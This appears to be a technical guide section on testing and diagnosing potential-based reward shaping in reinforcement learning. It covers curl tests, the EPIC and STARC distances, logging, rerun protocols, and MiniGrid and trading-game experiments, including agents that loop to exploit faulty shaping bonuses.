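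### The curl test

A programmer may have a shaping function but no potential to compare it with, for example because a language model wrote the code. Jenner and colleagues give a test that needs only the shaping rewards and γ. It uses pairs of two-step paths with the same start and end, which they call diamonds. The curl of a diamond is the discounted reward along one path minus the discounted reward along the other.

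Correct shaping gives γ²Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₀) on both paths, so the curl is zero. If the shaping code uses γ_s and the paths pass through states s₁ and u₁, the curl is

(γ_s − γ)[Φ(s₁) − Φ(u₁)].

The test therefore detects a wrong discount only where the two middle states have different potentials. On a grid where the potential is the negative distance to the goal, going right then up and going up then right often pass through states with equal potentials, so the curl is zero even if γ is missing. A better diamond compares stepping towards the goal and back with stepping away and back. The middle potentials then differ by 2, so omitting γ produces a curl of 0.02 when γ = 0.99.

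Jenner and colleagues proved that zero curl everywhere guarantees correct shaping in "diamond-complete" tasks, where any two transitions from the same state can lead to a common state on the following step. In other tasks, faulty code can pass the test. For example, if branches never rejoin, there may be no diamonds to check, in which case any reward that depends only on the states passes.

A maze in which the agent can undo every move meets the condition, since both paths can return to the start. The test then takes a simple form. For each state s, the out-and-back sum

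F(s, s′) + γF(s′, s)

must be the same for every neighbour s′. Calling this common value C(s) and solving the equations for s and s′ together gives F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), with Φ(s) = −C(s)/(1 − γ²). The test has recovered the hidden potential. With γ = 0.9, a state of potential 0.8 should give −0.152 through every neighbour. If γ is missing, it gives −0.03 through a neighbour of potential 0.5 and −0.08 through one of potential 0.

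Terminal states break the condition because the agent cannot step back out of them. The programmer can use the recovered potential to check steps into terminal states separately. The shaping reward for each should equal −Φ(s), where s is the state the agent leaves. The test should use only the shaping rewards, since the task reward usually has nonzero curl.

### EPIC and STARC

Researchers who learn reward functions from data measure how far a learned reward is from the true one, ignoring differences that do not affect behaviour. The same measures can compare a task reward with its shaped version, and the distance should be zero if the shaping is correct.

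EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which Gleave and colleagues introduced, first removes any potential shaping from each reward. It replaces R(s, a, s′) with

R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where S and S′ are states and A is an action, all drawn independently from chosen distributions. It then computes the correlation ρ between the two results over a chosen set of transitions. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which runs from 0 to 1.

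Putting a mismatched shaping term into this formula shows what EPIC measures. If m is the average potential, the terms cancel down to

(γ_s − γ)[Φ(s′) − m],

which is the residual reward minus its average. With equal discounts nothing is left. The γ in the formula has to be the learner's, however. A tester who enters γ = 1 will find a distance of zero for code that omits γ and a positive distance for correct code.

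A shaping error can change the optimal policy even when the EPIC distance is small. For example, suppose a task has 100 states, one of them a goal worth 1, with potentials spread evenly from 0 to 5. If the shaping code omits γ and the learner uses γ = 0.99, the distance over uniformly chosen transitions is only about 0.07, but an agent next to the goal at potential 5 will never enter the goal.

Gleave and colleagues prove that the loss from optimizing the wrong reward is at most 16K‖R‖D/(1 − γ), where D is the distance, ‖R‖ measures the size of the task reward and K measures how poorly the chosen transitions cover the ones that optimal policies use. With four actions and their general limit on K under uniform coverage, the bound in this example exceeds 400,000, although no policy in this task can lose more than 1. The bound is therefore too loose to set a tolerance for testing code, and any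 distance clearly above rounding error should count as a failure.

Adding a constant to every reward also leaves the EPIC distance unchanged. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) lists such shifts among the changes that preserve policies, which is true only for tasks that never end. To catch an added constant in a task that ends, the tester has to include the terminal state as a state that the agent never leaves and that gives zero reward, so that the constant no longer applies everywhere.

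The measure can also raise false alarms because it evaluates rewards on transitions that cannot happen. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) criticizes this practice for learned rewards, which are unreliable outside their training data. With handwritten shaping, an impossible jump from the start to the goal may produce a reward large enough to be clipped, even though no real step would.

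Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define a family of distances that take the environment's transitions into account. One version picks a fixed policy, such as acting at random, computes its value function V and replaces the reward with the expected value of

R(s, a, s′) − V(s) + γV(s′)

over the possible next states. Shaping changes V by −Φ, so correct shaping cancels. After scaling both results to the same size, the measure takes the distance between them. A STARC distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies identically, a stronger property than EPIC has.

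Skalse and colleagues compared such measures on 49,152 pairs of rewards in random tasks with 32 states and γ = 0.95. The correlation with the actual loss from optimizing the wrong reward was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.856 for this version of STARC. A version of STARC that measures size and distance differently had a correlation of 0.873.

Estimating the distance from samples is much less reliable. In Reacher, a simulated robot-arm task, Skalse and colleagues compared the original reward with a correctly shaped copy. The true distance was 0, but the estimate was about 0.9, compared with 1.7 for the reversed reward. They attribute the gap to noise, which can only increase the estimate. The estimates still ranked the rewards sensibly, but a programmer could not use them to decide whether shaping code is correct.

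STARC therefore suits a small version of the task that can be solved exactly, where a program can compute V without sampling. It also needs the learner's γ. Skalse and Abate used it to show that any mismatch between discounts, however small, is unsafe for some potential. On a small task, comparing exact Q-values is simpler and also shows which states are wrong, so a distance is mainly useful for ranking several faulty versions by severity.

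## Diagnosing an agent that has already been trained

A programmer can rarely identify the fault from a trained agent's bad behaviour alone, because correctly shaped agents can also loop, die early or fail to learn. Adding up an agent's rewards without discounting can also make correct shaping look broken. To tell these cases apart, the programmer needs logs that record the task and shaping rewards separately, and reruns that change one thing at a time.

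### What to log

For each episode, the program should record:

- the task return and the shaping return separately, each with and without the learner's discount
- the return after clipping and normalization, as the learner receives it
- how the episode ended, how long it lasted and what share of its steps returned to a state already visited
- the potentials of the first and last states

The task return shows whether the agent is accomplishing its task, and Bahrpeyma recommends tracking it throughout training. The program can also repeat the path-sum test on every training episode by subtracting the telescoped value, computed from the two potentials, from the discounted shaping return. The result should be zero.

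Without this subtraction, the shaping return is a poor warning sign because it includes −Φ(s₀). With a starting potential of −1, an agent that wanders until the time limit still collects about 1 from correct shaping. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* uses an automatic rule that flags an agent when its average shaped reward exceeds 0.5 and its success rate is below 20%. One agent that fit this pattern walked in circles to collect 0.02 for each forward step and succeeded about 5% of the time. But the rule would also flag an agent early in training that has correct shaping and a starting potential of −1. In one three-seed comparison, switching the rule off raised success from 71% to 100%, which suggests it had been raising false alarms.

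"Success" and "failure" can be too coarse to describe how an episode ended. In Grześ's example with two endings, the agent always reaches a goal, but the wrong one. The log should therefore name the terminal state and record episodes that hit the time limit separately.

Repeated states also don't prove that the shaping is faulty. In a deterministic environment, a memoryless greedy policy will loop as soon as it revisits a state. On a grid of 49 cells with four headings, an agent has at most 196 states, so any such episode that lasts 324 steps must contain a loop, whatever the cause. The discounted shaping reward for one loop is more informative. For a loop of k steps from s, it should be (γᵏ − 1)Φ(s), and any excess comes from a fault.

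### Signs and their look-alikes

| Sign | Faults that can cause it | How it can arise without a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Shaped return rises while task return stalls | one-sided bonus, clipping | negative potentials make undiscounted totals grow with episode length |
| Agent hovers near the goal | γ omitted with positive potentials | the potential exceeds the goal's reward, so early successes lower the agent's estimates |
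| Agent fails early on purpose | γ omitted with negative potentials, mean subtraction, high potential on a failure state | early in training, any ending pays −Φ(s) at once |
| Agent repeats a loop | clipping, one-sided bonus, unstable divisor | the agent has not learned the task |
| Behaviour changes with the learner's γ | fixed discount in the shaping code | a different γ can have a different best policy |
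| Behaviour changes with the offset of Φ | γ omitted, nonzero terminal potential, clipping | the offset changes early learning |

To interpret the effect of changing γ, the programmer needs unshaped agents trained with the same two values of γ. If their behaviour changes in the same way, the change comes from the task rather than the shaping. Changing the offset should affect only how the agent learns, but the effect can last for a whole training run.

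Müller and Kudenko saw this in a grid task with a reward of −1 per step. With γ = 0.95, the offset that suited their learner was about −20. They set the potential to zero when an episode reached its time limit, so the agent received a large positive reward for being cut off. Some runs got stuck moving back and forth into a non-goal state where an earlier episode had been cut off. Runs with this offset either learned very quickly or did not learn at all within 250,000 steps.

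### The MiniGrid study

Khabibullaev and Dandekar produced several of these signs in 160 training runs. They pre-registered the main experiments, fixing the conditions, measurements and statistical tests before the runs began. Their agent crosses a small grid from one corner to the opposite corner, through a single opening in a line of wall (SimpleCrossing) or lava (LavaCrossing). Entering lava ends the episode with no reward. Reaching the goal after n steps gives a reward of 1 − 0.9n/324, and episodes stop after 324 steps. The map changes every episode. The agent has no memory and sees only a window of 7×7 or 5×5 cells.

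Every run trained PPO for 3 million steps with γ = 0.99 and `VecNormalize`. Within each task and window, only the shaping differed, and each combination of task, window and shaping had ten runs. One potential was minus the straight-line distance to the goal, and another was minus the length of the shortest path around obstacles. Both were scaled to equal −1 at the start.

On LavaCrossing, the shortest-path potential raised the average success rate over training from 0.56 to 0.84 with the large window and from 0.44 to 0.79 with the small one. The straight-line potential made no clear difference on LavaCrossing, and it lowered the average from 0.94 to 0.82 on SimpleCrossing with the small window. Khabibullaev and Dandekar found no evidence that shaping helps more when the agent sees less.

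Correct shaping also increased early deaths. With the large window, lava ended 22.5% of unshaped episodes in the first 500,000 steps, compared with 28.9% under the shortest-path potential and 53.3% under the straight-line one. Halfway to the goal, stepping into lava gives a shaping reward of −Φ(s), or 0.5, while the best step towards the goal gives about 0.12. Dying and succeeding give the same discounted shaping total over a whole episode, but a new learner has not yet found the task reward it loses by dying. Lowering the potential beside the lava did not help, and 56.3% of early episodes ended in death. A lower potential there increases the shaping reward for stepping into the lava.

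Someone who saw only these deaths might suspect a rushing incentive. Computing the path-sum remainder would distinguish the two explanations, because the remainder is zero under correct shaping.

In 20 runs, ten on each task, the agent received the straight-line bonus for moving closer but no penalty for moving away. None learned the task, and nearly every evaluation episode contained a loop. In episodes that timed out, the agent collected 11.0 to 11.5 in undiscounted bonuses, compared with 2.05 to 2.50 under correct shaping with the same distances.

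Khabibullaev and Dandekar calculate that stepping back and forth between two cells takes six actions, including turns, and earns a reward of at most 0.118 per lap. Repeating this forever is worth about 2.0 after discounting. The logged totals work out to about 0.035 per step, nearly twice the rate of this loop, so the agents had learned to exploit longer loops with more reward per step. At that rate, looping forever is worth about 3.5, while walking to the goal in 20 steps is worth about 1.7, including the task reward.

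### Correct shaping that looked like a discount error

Loops also appeared under correct shaping. On SimpleCrossing with the small window, 3 of the 10 runs with the shortest-path potential never learned the task. Almost all their training episodes timed out, and every evaluation episode contained a loop. All 10 unshaped runs learned the task, and so did all 10 runs with the same potential and the large window.

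In the failed runs, the agent collected a total undiscounted reward of 2.51 to 2.77 in episodes that timed out, but only 2.11 to 2.14 in episodes that reached the goal. This looks like an incentive to wait. When the potential is negative, the correct shaping term adds a small bonus of (γ − 1)Φ(s′) on every step, even if the agent only turns in place. At a potential of −0.75, the bonus is 0.0075 per step, which adds up to 2.43 over 324 steps.

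Discounting reverses the comparison. The table compares an agent that reaches the goal in 20 steps with one that stops 9 steps short of it and stays there until the time limit. The shortest path from the start is 12 steps, and the totals include the task reward.

| Shaping code and total | Reaches the goal | Times out |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, undiscounted | 2.04 | 2.68 |
| Correct, discounted | 1.78 | 0.97 |
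| γ omitted, undiscounted | 1.94 | 0.25 |
| γ omitted, discounted | 1.69 | 0.25 |

The learner maximizes the discounted total, and by that measure success is clearly better. The undiscounted log makes the correct code look faulty and vice versa. The sign also doesn't match an omitted γ, which creates an incentive to rush when potentials are negative. The failed agents weren't maximizing the undiscounted total either, since they could have collected 3.24 by staying at the start.

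The per-step bonus might still have skewed PPO's training. PPO learns from individual rewards and short sums, so until the critic has learned V − Φ, a small reward for staying put can make it seem better than it is. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested this by adding 1 to the potential of every non-terminal state. This offset leaves the ranking of policies practically unchanged but turns the bonus for standing still into a small penalty. If the bonus was causing the loops, they should disappear.

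Shifting the potential did not reduce looping. The share of evaluation episodes with a loop was 47%, compared with 41% before the shift, and two of the ten runs with the shifted potential never learned. The shift did change the rewards as intended. In the eight runs that learned, timed-out episodes now received −0.61 to −0.85 in undiscounted shaping, while successful ones received −0.10 to −0.16. The per-step bonus therefore cannot fully explain the looping.

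The test could not settle much more than that, because the shift also weakened the reward for reaching the goal. From one step away, finishing after 20 steps originally earned a reward of about 1.03, but only 0.03 after the shift. Two of the four shifted runs still had a training success rate below 5% after 500,000 steps, compared with three of the ten original runs. Those two failures may therefore have had a different cause from the original three.

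Ten runs per condition are also too few. Even if the shift had removed every failure, the evidence would have been weak, because when 3 out of 20 runs fail for reasons unrelated to the shift, all three fall in the same group of ten about one time in five. The comparison with the unshaped agents has the same weakness, so it is uncertain whether shaping caused the loops.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar suggest two other explanations but do not test them. The critic may be unable to learn V − Φ from a small window, or `VecNormalize` may scale the shaping poorly.

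### Rerunning with one change at a time

Logs and path tests should come before any reruns, since they may be enough to find the fault without more training. Each rerun should use the same initial weights, random seeds, training length and evaluation as the failed runs.

| Change | If the failure disappears | If the failure stays |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the shaping term | shaping is involved, through a fault or an unhelpful potential | look at the task reward, its processing or the learner |
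| Set the shaping discount to the learner's factor | the discount was wrong | the discount is not the only cause |
| Clip only the task reward, then add shaping | clipping was breaking the cancellation | clipping of the shaping term is not the only cause |
| Replace the running divisor with a fixed one | the moving divisor was responsible | look for a subtracted mean or a bad scale |
| Set terminal potentials to zero | the agent was collecting a terminal potential | check how the learner treats time limits |
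| Train for longer, with correct shaping | the agent was learning slowly | examine exploration, the potential and the critic |

**Discount.** If the shaping code and the learner use different values of γ, the programmer should change the shaping code's γ to match the learner's and rerun the training. Changing the learner's γ instead would also change the task.

Clipping the task reward before adding the shaping term keeps the task the same, so any improvement comes from leaving the shaping term unclipped. Turning clipping off altogether would change the task reward too.

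**Normalization.** The fixed reward divisor should equal the running divisor's value at the end of the failed run. Removing normalization changes the scale of the rewards, which can ruin learning by itself. Wong and Campajola (2026), in *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough*, multiplied every reward by 100 in a simulated trading task. This cannot change which policy is best, but it lowered the average payoff from −5.75 to −34.99 and worsened the results for all five seeds. In `VecNormalize`, the switch that freezes the reward divisor also freezes the statistics used to scale observations, so the programmer has to freeze the divisor separately.

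If the program also subtracts a mean from the rewards, a separate rerun should skip that subtraction but keep the divisor. If the agent then performs better, that suggests the subtraction had given it an incentive to shorten or lengthen episodes.

**Terminal potentials.** Setting the final shaping reward to zero differs from setting the terminal potential to zero. Grześ proposed zeroing the final shaping reward in earlier work but later showed that this fails, because it leaves γᴺ⁻¹Φ(s_N₋₁) in the shaping total. The agent can then gain reward by reaching a high-potential state just before the episode ends.

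At a time limit, the right potential for the last state depends on how the learner values that state. Grześ sets the potential to zero because his learner gives that state zero value. Khabibullaev and Dandekar keep the usual potential because their learner adds an estimate of the remaining value. Changing only the potential or only the learner would introduce a new fault.

Two faults, such as an omitted γ and a high potential on the goal, can also mask each other's effects. Correcting only the terminal potential may make the agent stop beside the goal. A repair that brings the path sum closer to its correct value should stay in place for the next rerun, even if the agent performs worse.

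Three seeds are rarely enough to interpret the outcome. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* reports a rerun that switched off a rule for detecting stalled learning. The rule needed more than 1,000 episodes before it could act, and the trial runs had only 500, so switching it off could not have had any effect. Success still fell from 71% to 18%. Some of that drop may have come from newly generated reward functions, but a programmer could easily have attributed it to the rule.

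### When the reward is correct and the agent still fails

Wong and Campajola's experiment shows how to investigate plain slow learning. They trained PPO to act as a broker in a trading game whose best action has an exact formula, and confirmed that their reward code matched the mathematics to floating-point precision. When clients placed random orders, PPO still lost money, although the best policy would have earned about 0.13.

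They then changed one component at a time. Neither removing a small correction from the reward nor removing the price from the agent's input made a consistent difference. Next, they added correct shaping, using the exact value function as the potential, which is ideal in theory. The average payoff rose by 1.57, but the 95% interval ran from −5.00 to 8.14, and only three of the five seeds improved.

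The critic was a more likely cause than the size of the network. Its predictions separated good situations from bad ones, explaining about 93% of the variance in returns, which would normally look healthy. But when Wong and Campajola compared two nearby actions in each of 120 states, the critic picked the better one only 51.7% of the time, barely above chance. The network was probably large enough, because the same kind of network came close to reproducing the best actions when they trained it on those actions directly in a simpler version without random orders.

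A programmer whose simulator can restart from a chosen state can check how the critic ranks two actions by trying both from that state, letting the current policy finish the episode many times after each one, and comparing the average returns with the critic's ranking. If the path sums are correct but the critic ranks actions no better than chance, further changes to the shaping discount are unlikely to help.
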